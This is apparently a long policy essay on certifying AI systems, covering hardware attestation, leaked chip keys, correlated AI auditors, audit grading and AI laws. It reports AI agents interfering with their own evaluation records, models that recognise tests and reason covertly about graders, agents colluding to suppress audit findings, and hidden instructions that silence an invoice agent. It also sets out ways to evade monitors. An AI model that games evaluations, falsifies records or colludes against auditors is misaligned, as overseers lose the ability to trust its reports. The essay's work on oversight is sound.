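An auditor could run the same test on chips from two makers and accept the result only if both agree. How much this helps depends on whether a firm that can beat one chip can usually beat the other. Ghanem and Al-Bander use the standard mathematics of joint failures to work out how often an AI system and the AI auditor checking it both miss the same fault, and it applies equally well to two chips. If a cheating firm has probability *p* of beating each chip, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two successes, then:

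chance of beating both = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

Suppose a cheating firm has a 30% chance of beating each of two chips. If the chips' weaknesses are unrelated, 9% of cheating firms beat both. With a correlation of 0.5, 19.5% do. With a correlation of 1, 30% do, so the second chip adds no protection.

If the firm being certified owns both machines, the two makers' protections will probably tend to fail together. Intel, AMD and Arm all exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees, and the TEE.fail attack worked on both Intel and AMD processors. A second maker helps more when the weakness is confined to one company, such as the AMD flaw of April 2026 or a dishonest employee with access to signing keys.

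Each chip has its own key, so once someone discovers that a key has leaked, the maker can revoke it and verifiers can reject its signatures from then on. But the leak can go unnoticed, because a statement signed with a stolen key is mathematically identical to a genuine one. Academic researchers announce their successes, whereas a firm that has stolen the key from its own chip has every reason to keep quiet. Even after someone discovers the theft, the verifier may not know when it happened, and so may not know which earlier certificates to withdraw. The firm can also buy another chip and start again.

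### A sealed enclosure around the AI chip

A more ambitious response is to build the tamper resistance that today's makers don't promise. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a device called flexHEG in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. The device is meant to let even rival states check claims about how AI chips are used.

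One design puts the AI chip, its memory and a second processor, the "guarantee processor", inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can monitor the data and instructions going in and out. It checks claims about the chip's work, then signs and encrypts its reports. Guarantee processors in different enclosures can also combine their findings. For instance, thousands of them could confirm that a developer had trained a model with fewer than a given number of operations, without revealing the exact number.

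If someone tries to open the enclosure, a tamper-detection system wipes the secrets inside, including the signing key, much as an IAEA electronic seal does. It can also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues keep this system apart from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

The device can only report, or it can also enforce rules, for example by stopping a training run that exceeds a limit. Either the chip's owner alone or a group of states acting together could set those rules. The chip might stop working unless its software is updated every three months.

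Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is technically feasible, but they wrote in April 2025 that very strong physical security and sophisticated checking software could take several years to develop. Early versions might rely on ordinary locks, seals, sensors and cameras around existing servers, and wipe the memory if a sensor detected an intruder. These would be weaker than the full design, but they could be in place much sooner and make it harder to attack a server unnoticed.

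The full design also faces objections. Baker and colleagues expect technical, logistical and security problems, and note that the strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip. Owners would presumably worry that a false alarm from a faulty sensor could destroy a very expensive chip, and that nobody could replace a failed part without breaking the seal. Petrie and colleagues concede that a worldwide system for controlling computing would have "significant potential for abuse". They would limit this by requiring several major states to approve every rule, or by leaving out enforcement. They also accept that simpler methods might make the device unnecessary if the states involved trusted each other enough.

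Starting the research seems easier to justify than relying on its result. A certifier in late 2026 can't assume that such an enclosure will be available when it needs one, so it would do better to arrange custody of the machines it has.

### When the chip maker is the one you don't trust

Even with a perfect enclosure, the verifier would still have to trust the chip's maker. The verifier accepts a chip's key because the maker has signed a certificate for it, and the maker's certificates all lead back to a root key. Anyone who controls the root key could issue a certificate for a program that imitates a chip. Without physically tampering with any machine, the program's owner could then use it to sign any statement.

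An ordinary factory is unlikely to persuade Intel to do this. The risk is greater when the chip maker has its own interest in the certificate. Google, for example, designs both AI chips and AI models. If those chips produced the attestations for Google's own models, the certified party would hold the root key, and the attestations would be little better than self-attestation.

States have more reason for suspicion. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American companies, and the US government could secretly order one of them to certify a false key or leave a hidden weakness in a chip. China would therefore be unwise to accept an attestation from an American chip as proof that an American laboratory was keeping an agreement. The United States would have the same doubts about a Chinese chip. The concern also extends beyond rivals. SC Media notes that European governments see confidential computing as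 a key technology for "sovereign" clouds. They would still have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

States could inspect the hardware. Baker and colleagues propose scanning a chip's physical layout and checking that it matches the published design, a method that still needs research. Petrie and colleagues would open the design and the source code to experts from the other side, take sample chips apart, and put the factories under international oversight. But inspectors can't tell from taking a chip apart whether its maker kept a copy of the key, so the two sides would also have to supervise key creation.

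Baker and colleagues suggest not relying on the chip alone. They describe six largely independent layers of verification, five of which don't depend on trusting the chip.

| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Signed records of what the chip ran | The supplier may be untrustworthy |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Nobody can yet reliably tell what work the data represent |
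| Physical sensors | Power use and similar measurements | The estimates need better models and separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report violations | The accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Answers from staff | Accomplices may lie undetected |
| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted communications | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

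A network tap intercepts the data that chips exchange and compares it with the work the owner has declared. Engineers could add some versions to existing chips, including chips that nobody trusts. Both sides would vet the tap, which should be easier than vetting a modern AI chip because the tap has a much narrower job. But a tap that captures enough data to detect cheating may also capture enough for someone to steal a model, so the owner would want that data analysed in a place that both sides control.

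Whoever vets the taps would also have to make sure that no chips can communicate around them. Neither taps nor power meters reveal anything about a data centre that its owner has hidden. Petrie and colleagues propose monitoring the chip factories and registering every powerful chip, with intelligence agencies looking for whatever this misses.

A check that can sometimes be evaded may still hold an agreement together if it catches cheating quickly. In a simple model by Petrie and colleagues, an agreement stays stable if a state that breaks it would have no more than a 75% chance of winning the race that follows. The participants must also put the chance of catastrophe without coordination at 10% or more, and value winning at less than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. These thresholds fit a rough calculation in which losing and catastrophe both count as zero. Breaking the agreement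 is then worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, against 1 for keeping it. Late detection makes cheating more attractive by raising the chance of winning, so a forged attestation that delayed detection by a year could do a lot of damage.

### When a genuine record covers only part of the matter

Hardware can also work correctly and still produce a misleading record. The web-checking company that Ghanem and Al-Bander discuss had to exclude 82 of its 3,413 public addresses because it might have read only part of the response. For 74 of those, its instrument had cut the response off at the size limit. Running the instrument in a TEE would not have fixed this, because the TEE would have signed the incomplete records.

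The company also found that 294 of the 298 pages whose digest changed between visits had the same length as before. An attested program that used the simpler check of comparing only lengths would have run correctly and still reported "no change" for those 294 pages.

Nobody cheated in these cases, but a developer that knew the limits could exploit them. Suppose an attested safety test checks only the first 2,000 words of each answer. A developer could train its model to put anything dangerous after that point. It would then control the evidence without touching the hardware, because every record would correctly show that the model had passed the approved test.

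Ghanem and Al-Bander's remedy is to attach a statement of scope to each important record. This statement doesn't affect their evidence grade, because someone can tamper with a complete observation and hardware can attest to an incomplete one. An audit would instead report what share of its important records have a declared scope. Preferably, the testing program should write the statement inside the TEE and include it in the signed data. If the certified party adds the statement afterwards, its claim that the record is complete is only self-attestation.

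Some relevant facts never reach the chip. Petrie and colleagues give the example of an AI system that searches software for security flaws, where the computation may be the same whether its user wants to repair or exploit them. A certificate about purpose needs evidence from outside the machine, such as the customer's contracts or what happened to the flaws afterwards.

### What an imperfect boundary is worth

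The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) argues in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that defenders of this hardware cannot dismiss the attacks for requiring physical access, because "that's exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". If he is right, a certificate based on attestation may be worse than admitting that nobody has checked, because people will trust the certificate more than it deserves.

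A boundary can be useful even if some firms get past it. In the earlier example, 80 of 100 firms comply and 76 of those pass, while only a tenth of the 20 non-compliant firms pass, so a customer can be about 97% confident that a certified firm complies. Now suppose that 30% of the non-compliant firms can beat the boundary and always pass. That gives six false passes, plus an average of 1.4 from the other 14 firms. The customer's confidence falls to 76 out of 83.4, or about 91%.

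| Non-compliant firms that beat the boundary | Non-compliant firms that pass | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 97% |
| 9% | 3.6 | 95% |
| 30% | 7.4 | 91% |
| 90% | 18.2 | 81% |

At 30%, the certificate still raises the customer's confidence from its initial 80% by nearly two thirds as much as a perfect boundary would. But the likelihood ratio of a pass falls from 9.5 to about 2.6, and about one certificate in 11 belongs to a non-compliant firm, up from one in 39. A customer who knows this can ask for more evidence, but one who still believes the 97% figure will take on more than three times the risk they expect, which is the false assurance that worries critics.

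Nobody has measured the real percentage, and it surely varies. The price of the parts is a poor guide, because $159 is trivial next to the value of a certificate for a major AI model. A firm might be deterred by needing skilled people who will keep the secret, and by the chance that an inspector finds the device. It would also have less of an excuse if caught. A contractor that types 104 into a form can later call it a mistake, but a firm that forges a chip's signature can't plausibly do the same. In Perez-Richet and Skreta's terms, the hardware raises the cost of faking, and the certificate stays informative as long as that cost is high compared with what approval is worth.

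The last row of the table may be more accurate than the first if a firm keeps the machine in its own building without outside supervision, at least if the certificate is worth billions. The second row is more plausible when an independent party holds the machine and checks it for tampering unannounced.

The hardware's value also depends on what it replaces. If it replaces a signed form, even a leaky boundary is probably an improvement. But the public may end up worse off if a certifier gives up surprise inspections because the chip seems to make them unnecessary. In the 30% case, if the certifier kept the inspections and they caught half of the non-compliant firms that would otherwise pass, confidence would rise from 91% back to about 95%.

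## What if the AI system being certified writes the records itself?

A factory that wants to fake its smoke readings needs people to do it, because neither the chimney nor the meter prepares the records. An AI system can prepare its own, as a coding agent does when it repairs a program and then writes the tests for that repair. Dykstra points out that software security has long relied on people examining an object that plays no part in the examination, an assumption that doesn't hold for AI agents.

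AI certification therefore has two certified parties, the developer and its AI system. The developer wants the certificate and is responsible for it. The system produces much of the evidence and can mislead the developer as easily as the certifier, so an honest developer can hand over every record it has without knowing that some are false.

If a system that broke the rules would have written the same report, the report is no evidence that the system followed them. This is true whether the false report would come from deception, training that rewarded good-looking results, or a mistake, so the certifier doesn't have to settle whether the system has motives.

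The usual deterrents apply only to the developer. A regulator can fine a company, and a manager can question a colleague who approved a bad change. But as Dykstra notes, when an AI agent approves a change, nobody is responsible unless the organisation has decided who answers for it.

Protected hardware also guards against the developer more than against the AI system. A TEE blocks the machine's owner from accessing the program inside it, but the AI model runs inside it too. The Attestable Audits protocol therefore confines the model to a sandbox within the TEE. A certifier would need a similar barrier wherever a model can run its own commands.

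METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents interfered with their own evaluation, including some records of what they had done. METR is an independent evaluation organisation, but it also depended on OpenAI, which supplied the transcripts and could remove non-public information. METR states that, apart from the redactions it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions.

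### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen had to write software that could recognise an emissions test. AI models can often recognise tests without anyone having programmed them to.

In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, from the research programme LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), measured this ability in 12 models. Each model read 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and answered up to five questions about each one, such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally. A transcript's score, from 0 to 1, was the share of answers that pointed to a test. Questions that work well on one model can fail on another, so the researchers chose the best set for each model from a list of 20.

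They then calculated how often a random test transcript would score higher than a random transcript from real use. Guessing would give 50%. The 12 models got between 76% and 89%, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. The newest of the 12 date from early 2026, so their successors are probably better. The figures are approximate because the style of the model that wrote a real-use transcript also affected its score, and the researchers could only partly correct for this.

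Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that UK AISI asked two successive Claude models, after an interaction, whether it had been a test. Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time, but the rate at which the models raised the subject themselves fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A developer who counted only unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

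A model's written reasoning, which it produces before an answer, can also leave this out. Anthropic's researchers looked at the internal activity of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In about 29% of audit transcripts, they found signs that it was considering whether it was being tested, according to *Section 4a*, hugobowne's unofficial notes on the company's report. The model also occasionally reasoned internally about how a grader would score its work, and even about obscuring something, without mentioning any of this in its written reasoning.

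The evidence on whether models behave differently once they recognise a test is mixed. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) recounts 2025 work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which removing a model's awareness of being tested reliably increased its misbehaviour. When Anthropic suppressed the corresponding internal signals in Opus 4.6, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased modestly, according to an Anthropic passage that Zvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic writes that awareness of tests has had "only modest behavioral effects" so far in its later Sonnet 5. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour, and another which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

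Most models therefore probably don't behave very differently under test yet, but a certifier can't tell from a good test result which ones do. A test can also make a model look worse than it would be in real use, because the model may behave worse if it believes its actions have no real consequences. After an agent took real-world actions during a UK AISI security test, the institute could not determine how far the agent had believed the scenario was fictional.

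Certifiers have already lost evidence because models recognized that they were being tested. In October 2025, Anthropic declined to publish full results from one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often remarked that the scenarios were tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). An outside evaluator later refused to issue an alignment assessment of another model for much the same reason, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed sabotage, but the researchers also had to examine whether the models could tell the simulated laboratory from a real one.

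Hardware that proves which model an auditor tested does not address this, because the same weights can behave differently in use. More realistic tests should help. Researchers have also trained a model to behave differently when tested, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved during a test as it did with real users. But that method requires access to the model's internals, which the developer controls if the model is commercial.

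### Three scores for one audit

Ghanem and Al-Bander's three scales for grading audits cover both the developer and the system. The scales are P (for "principal"), S (for "substrate") and E (for "evidence"). A system's substrate includes its underlying model, tools and safety filters.

| Score | P: who controls the auditor | S: what the auditor shares with the system | E: what the evidence can withstand |
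|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model, instructions, filters, tools and hosting | Nothing; it is the agent's own report |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Tools, filters or hosting, but a different model version | Changes by the agent |
| 2 | A separate firm that the audited party hires and pays | At most a cloud provider | Later changes by the operator or provider as well |
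| 3 | A third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI components and no data path | Invention by the provider as well |

The audit's grade is the lowest of three scores, P, S and E. The evidence score, E, is the lowest score given to any record the auditor's opinion relies on, so a single unsigned log can lower the grade of an otherwise excellent audit. If a company won't disclose which components its system uses, S cannot exceed 1.

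Most outside audits of algorithms today earn a 2 for P, because the audited company pays. Auditors who would earn a 3 barely exist.

### What logging, witnessing and attestation each add

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to check suppliers' invoices, and the agent lets a duplicate through. At grade 0, the only evidence is the agent's monthly report on its own work. The agent might leave the duplicate out of the report, or might never have noticed it.

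Logging raises the evidence to grade 1. Software outside the agent automatically records each action, so the agent no longer decides what goes into its record. But the company's administrators, or the firm that hosts the agent, can still edit the log. The grade also assumes that the agent cannot get into the logging system. An agent that obtains administrator access can edit the log too, and the evidence is then little better than the monthly report.

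Outside witnessing raises the evidence to grade 2. Each signed record goes into an append-only log that an outsider can check, so even an agent that has broken into the logging system cannot change earlier entries undetected. The hosting firm could still submit a false record for witnessing.

Attestation raises the record to grade 3 by tying it to approved software running in protected hardware. This is meant to stop the hosting firm from inventing the record.

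Even at grade 3, an agent's explanation may be false. Hardware can prove that the agent wrote "no duplicates found" at 10:15 and that nobody has changed the sentence since, but the auditor has to compare the invoices to learn whether it is true.

### Why a second AI from the same family adds little

There may be too many records for people to read. METR's investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts of Claude models for security incidents. The search found four incidents that the company already knew about and no others as serious. That is some evidence that the search worked, but it could still have missed a kind of incident that Claude models tend to overlook.

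Adding more AI reviewers helps less than their number suggests. If *n* reviewers make errors with an average correlation of ρ between any two of them, their combined judgement is about as reliable as that of this many fully independent reviewers:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from survey sampling, where it corrects for people in the same household or town giving similar answers. Nine reviewers count as nine if the correlation between them is 0, and as one if it is 1. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the formula to a panel of nine AI judges that provided about two independent votes. This implies a correlation of about 0.44, since 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) is roughly 2. At that correlation, no number of judges would count as more than 1/0.44, or about 2.3.

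The panel comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the models, which gives 2.18 effective votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if they had been independent. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

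Hard sentence pairs produce shared errors even among judges with nothing in common. Kohli found that difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the shortfall from what independent judges would have achieved on this task.

These judges came from different companies. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI-labelled product data, compared judges within and across model families. It found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Switching to a judge from another family therefore helps more than giving the same model new instructions, but the judges are still far from fully independent.

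Models can also favour work by models from their own family. hugobowne reports in *Section 4b* that two recent Claude models showed almost no such preference, so newer models may do this less. But even an unbiased auditor can miss what the audited system missed, because a hidden instruction that fools one model will tend to fool a closely related model that reads the same document.

For this reason, a score of 3 for S requires an ordinary program with fixed rules for the most important checks, or at least no shared AI component. Using models from several vendors is not enough. A program that compares invoice numbers cannot inherit a model's blind spot, but it can inherit a fault in the data feed, and it will find only what it was written to find. A person who repeats the check also shares none of the AI components. Under Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol, AI systems may gather evidence, but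 a named person with the authority to withhold the opinion has to sign it.

### The invoice agent under audit

Ghanem and Al-Bander work through an agent that matches purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts. They consider four faults that it has already missed or that its own records conceal:

- A hidden instruction in a supplier's note stops the agent from raising an alarm.
- A supplier sends a duplicate invoice with different payment details.
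- An operator rewrites the log of alarms afterwards.
- The agent and an auditing agent secretly coordinate to suppress a finding.

A company's internal audit team brings in a second agent from the same model family and relies on the hosting firm's logs. Its scores are P = 1, S = 0 and E = 1. The model assumes that each agent misses a fault 10% of the time and that 90% of those misses have a shared cause, which gives a correlation of about 0.89. If the first agent has missed a fault, the second catches it with probability (1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.89), or about 10%. An internal team is assumed to report 60% of what it finds, so the audit reports 5.9% of the missed faults of the first two kinds. It reports none of the other two kinds, because the hosting firm's logs would not reveal tampering.

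| Audit | P, S, E | Hidden instruction | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log | Secret coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, ordinary logs | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, witnessed logs | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90% | 8.9% |
| Internal team, no shared components, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% | 60% | 60% | 51.6% |
| Outside firm, no shared components, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% | 90% | 90% | 77.3% |
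| Regulator's auditor, no shared components, ordinary logs | 3, 3, 1 | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In this model, a company gains little by hiring an outside firm that uses the same AI. A regulator's own auditor cannot detect a rewritten log without better evidence.

Ghanem and Al-Bander chose these parameters, and nobody has measured them, so the percentages are not detection rates for any real audit. With other plausible values, the 5.9% ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. That figure also excludes anything the human team might find by checking invoices itself, because it covers only the second agent's contribution.

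Even that range may be too pessimistic. If we replace the assumed correlation of 0.89 with the 0.53 that *SynthAVE* measured within families, the second agent catches about 42% of the missed faults and the audit finds about 25%. But the true correlation could well be higher than 0.53, because labelling products is a different task from the invoice example, where the agents share tools and safety filters as well as a model family. The two zeros follow from the logs and do not depend on the correlation.

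### Testing the weakest-link rule

The argument for taking the lowest score is that a cheat needs only one weakness to exploit. Ghanem and Al-Bander tested this rule on all 64 combinations of the three scores. For each combination, they calculated the detection rate for the fault the audit was worst at finding, since a cheat could choose that fault, and compared it with the rate implied by the lowest score.

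Averaging the three scores overstated an audit's protection in 92% of combinations, compared with 27% for taking the lowest score and 16% for multiplying the scores together. Multiplying also ranked the audits slightly more accurately, but it understated their protection more often. Ghanem and Al-Bander keep the lowest score partly because it is easy to read and shows the weak point, though they concede that it is not the best predictor.

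The grade can also mislead. An internal team with no shared components and attested records gets a 1, yet in the model it finds at least 51.6% of every fault. An audit that scores 2 on all three scales gets a 2 but finds as little as 45.8%. Across all combinations, the minimum for audits graded 1 ranges from 0% to 51.6%. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three scores, and they treat their own suggested minimum scores for risky systems as placeholders.

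They also accept two other objections. The model ignores false alarms, so an auditor that flagged every invoice would look perfect. Measurements of pairs of reviewers can't show how many faults would get past a large panel. With the same miss rate and a correlation of 0.44, the share of faults that nine auditors all miss could be 4.6% or 0.9%, depending on whether some faults are impossible for any auditor to catch or just harder to catch than others.

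The four faults also make attestation look useless, because none of them requires an evidence score of 3, which protects against a hosting firm that invents records before anyone witnesses them. When Ghanem and Al-Bander added invented records as a fifth fault, every audit with an evidence score below 3 fell to zero, and only 12 of the 64 combinations offered any protection against a cheat who could choose the fault. A company that trusts its hosting firm might reasonably leave the fifth fault out, but a certifier can't do so if the developer hosts its own model.

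## When is a company's own word enough, and what do AI rules require?

Witnessed logs, outside auditors and attested hardware all cost money, and many claims don't justify the expense. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires developers of frontier models (those trained with an exceptionally large amount of computing) to publish the languages that each new model supports. This claim doesn't need an auditor, because anyone who speaks one of the listed languages can test it in a minute.

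Self-attestation is also quick. No assessor has to learn how the product works, and an AI developer that changes its model every few weeks doesn't have to wait for a new report each time. The company also usually knows the most about its product, including which tests it only just passed. Brundage and colleagues, who want far more outside auditing of AI, accept that a small start-up might abandon a product if it had to undergo even a light audit. Much product law therefore relies on the company's own declaration, as American car safety law does.

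### How large the penalty has to be

Self-attestation can work if lying doesn't pay. Suppose a company would gain *g* from a false statement, the authorities would catch it with probability *q*, and getting caught would cost it *F*. On average, lying brings in *g* and costs *qF*, so a company that cares only about money will tell the truth if

*qF* > *g*

If the gain is $1 million and the chance of detection is 5%, the penalty has to exceed $20 million, or $19 million if the company also has to hand back the gain when caught. A 20% chance of detection, matching the share of readings that engineers re-checked in Gujarat, would lower the required penalty to $5 million, while a chance of one in a thousand would raise it to $1 billion. The penalty can include lost customers and lawsuits as well as fines.

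The chance of detection depends on evidence the company does not control, such as a customer's complaint, a whistleblower's report or a random inspection. Self-attestation therefore suits claims that outsiders would eventually find to be false. It works much less well for a claim that a model failed to help with biological weapons when tested, because few outsiders can repeat the test. If the developer ran it five times and deleted four of the results, investigators might have nothing to find. When violations leave no trace, *q* is close to zero and no realistic penalty is large enough to deter them.

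A penalty also comes too late if the harm is irreversible. The Illinois law concerns "catastrophic" risks, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A large fine might deter most companies, but it cannot undo the harm done by one that isn't deterred, and a company cannot pay more than it owns.

Illinois does not penalise a false statement about catastrophic risk if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. That is fair, but it means the penalty does little about the unconscious bias that Moore and colleagues measured. Candour can also put a company at a disadvantage. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a developer that documents its model's weaknesses gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors a list of them, while a rival that says little avoids the trouble. Heavier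 fines for false statements could make this worse by giving companies a reason not to run tests whose results they might misreport.

### The EU's two routes

The EU's AI Act places duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education and migration. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out how a provider, the company that puts the system on the market, shows that it has met these duties. For every category of stand-alone high-risk system except biometrics, the provider uses "internal control", with no outside assessor. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* gives the text of this procedure, which requires the provider to verify its own quality management system and examine its own technical documentation. The company therefore both supplies the evidence and assesses it, and public authorities can check its work only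 afterwards.

A provider can also decide that its system is not high-risk, even though it falls into one of the listed categories. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, still requires the provider to document that decision and register the system, but simplifies what it has to register. Authorities can ask for the document.

For biometric systems, such as face recognition, a provider can use internal control only if it has fully applied the official European technical standards or their substitutes. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent assessor that a national government has designated. The provider can choose any notified body, but a public authority does the assessment if the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions.

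Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the provider's quality system and technical documentation, then keeps the provider under surveillance. It can ask for the data used to train and test the system, and must run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. It can demand access to the trained model only as a last resort. A notified body can produce some evidence itself, although it starts from documentation the provider wrote.

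In a few cases, the July amendments stop providers from choosing their own assessor. If one company makes both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it, the Commission's AI Office is generally responsible for any third-party assessment, and the Commission assigns the work to a notified body. The provider still pays that body directly. This partly resembles the use of assigned auditors in Gujarat, but it will affect few systems because most stand-alone systems are never assessed by a notified body.

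AI inside a regulated product follows the assessment procedure for that product. If the product's rules let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by following official standards, the manufacturer can still avoid it, but only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

None of these assessments is compulsory yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Union cited late technical standards and late national arrangements for assessment as reasons for the delay. The Commission can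 later extend notified-body assessment to the other stand-alone categories, after considering how well internal control works and whether there are enough assessors.

Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can follow a voluntary EU code of practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Brundage and colleagues say the code requires signatories to obtain independent outside evaluations, including after release, at least if they can find qualified evaluators. That condition could matter a good deal while evaluators are scarce. At the start of 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed the code.

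### Three American states

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) notes that the Illinois law closely follows California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act in its definitions and thresholds. The three laws place their heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Regulators still have to rely on the developer for the operation count. Such a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the reporting deadline as 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The California law has applied since January 2026, and the New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

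Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) observes that the California and New York laws, like parts of the EU's, generally rely on developers to assess and disclose their own risks. State officials can punish a false statement if they learn of it. California and Illinois protect whistleblowers, which makes officials more likely to find out.

Illinois goes further by requiring a yearly independent audit from 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent in the other two states' laws. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. This arrangement would score 2 for control of the auditor on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale.

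The developer must give the auditor access to everything "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It can insist that the auditor read documents on its premises, and can restrict copying and even note-taking. These rules protect trade secrets, but an auditor without notes will find it hard to defend a disputed finding.

The audit covers whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, above all by following its own framework. Because the developer writes the framework, it sets much of the standard it is audited against, and a vague promise would be easy to keep. The auditor does not have to test any model, but the law requires a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, which may reveal that the company has not put its framework into practice.

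The developer must publish the report with redactions within 30 days of receiving it. The developer decides what to redact and must describe and justify each type of redaction as far as secrecy allows. State officials who ask for the report also get a redacted version, although the developer must keep the full one until five years after it withdraws the model. Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor confirm that any public summary is fair, but Illinois did not adopt this safeguard.

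The penalties look too weak to meet the deterrence condition. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. With a 5% chance of detection, a $1 million fine deters only lies worth less than $50,000. Even if detection were certain, the maximum first fine would not deter a lie worth $2 million, which is less than two days' revenue for the smallest company subject to the audit rule. Skipping the audit altogether would be easy to detect, but the first fine might cost no more than a thorough audit. Embarrassment and lost business will probably deter large developers more than the fines do. Article 99 of the EU's AI Act at least ties fines to company size, allowing up to 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the high-risk duties.

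### Rules for the certifiers

A company can also seek a voluntary certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates, such as the competence of their auditors. It builds on a general standard that forbids certifiers from advising a company on the management system they are certifying.

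These rules make the auditor more reliable but do little to change the evidence, which still comes from interviews with the company's staff and samples of the records it keeps. The certificate covers how the company manages AI, so a company could hold one honestly and still release a dangerous model.

| Rule | Who produces the evidence | Who judges it | Who else can check | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
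| EU internal control | The company | The company | Public authorities, afterwards | From December 2027 |
| EU notified body | The company, plus any tests the body runs | The notified body | Public authorities | From December 2027 |
| EU code of practice | The company and outside evaluators | The company | The EU's AI Office | Now, for signatories |
| California and New York laws | The company | The company | State officials, with limited access | January 2026 and January 2027 |
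| Illinois audit | The company | An auditor it chooses and pays | State officials, through a redacted report | From January 2028 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The company | A certifier it chooses and pays | The body that accredits the certifier | Now, voluntary |

### A proposal for deeper audits

Brundage and colleagues published *Frontier AI Auditing* in January 2026, before Illinois passed its law. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a favourable report on one model can mislead. A developer might submit its best-behaved public model while its staff use a more dangerous one internally. It might also loosen a safety filter the week after the audit. They therefore propose that a certificate state the model version and settings it covers, and that it lapse or be downgraded when these change materially.

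They define four "AI Assurance Levels", which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | Rough cost | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | The model from outside, with some filters off, and a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Several months | Internal safety documents, samples of logs, and staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud |
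| 3 | Several years | All models, including their weights, and any process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Fraud that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous | All of this, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

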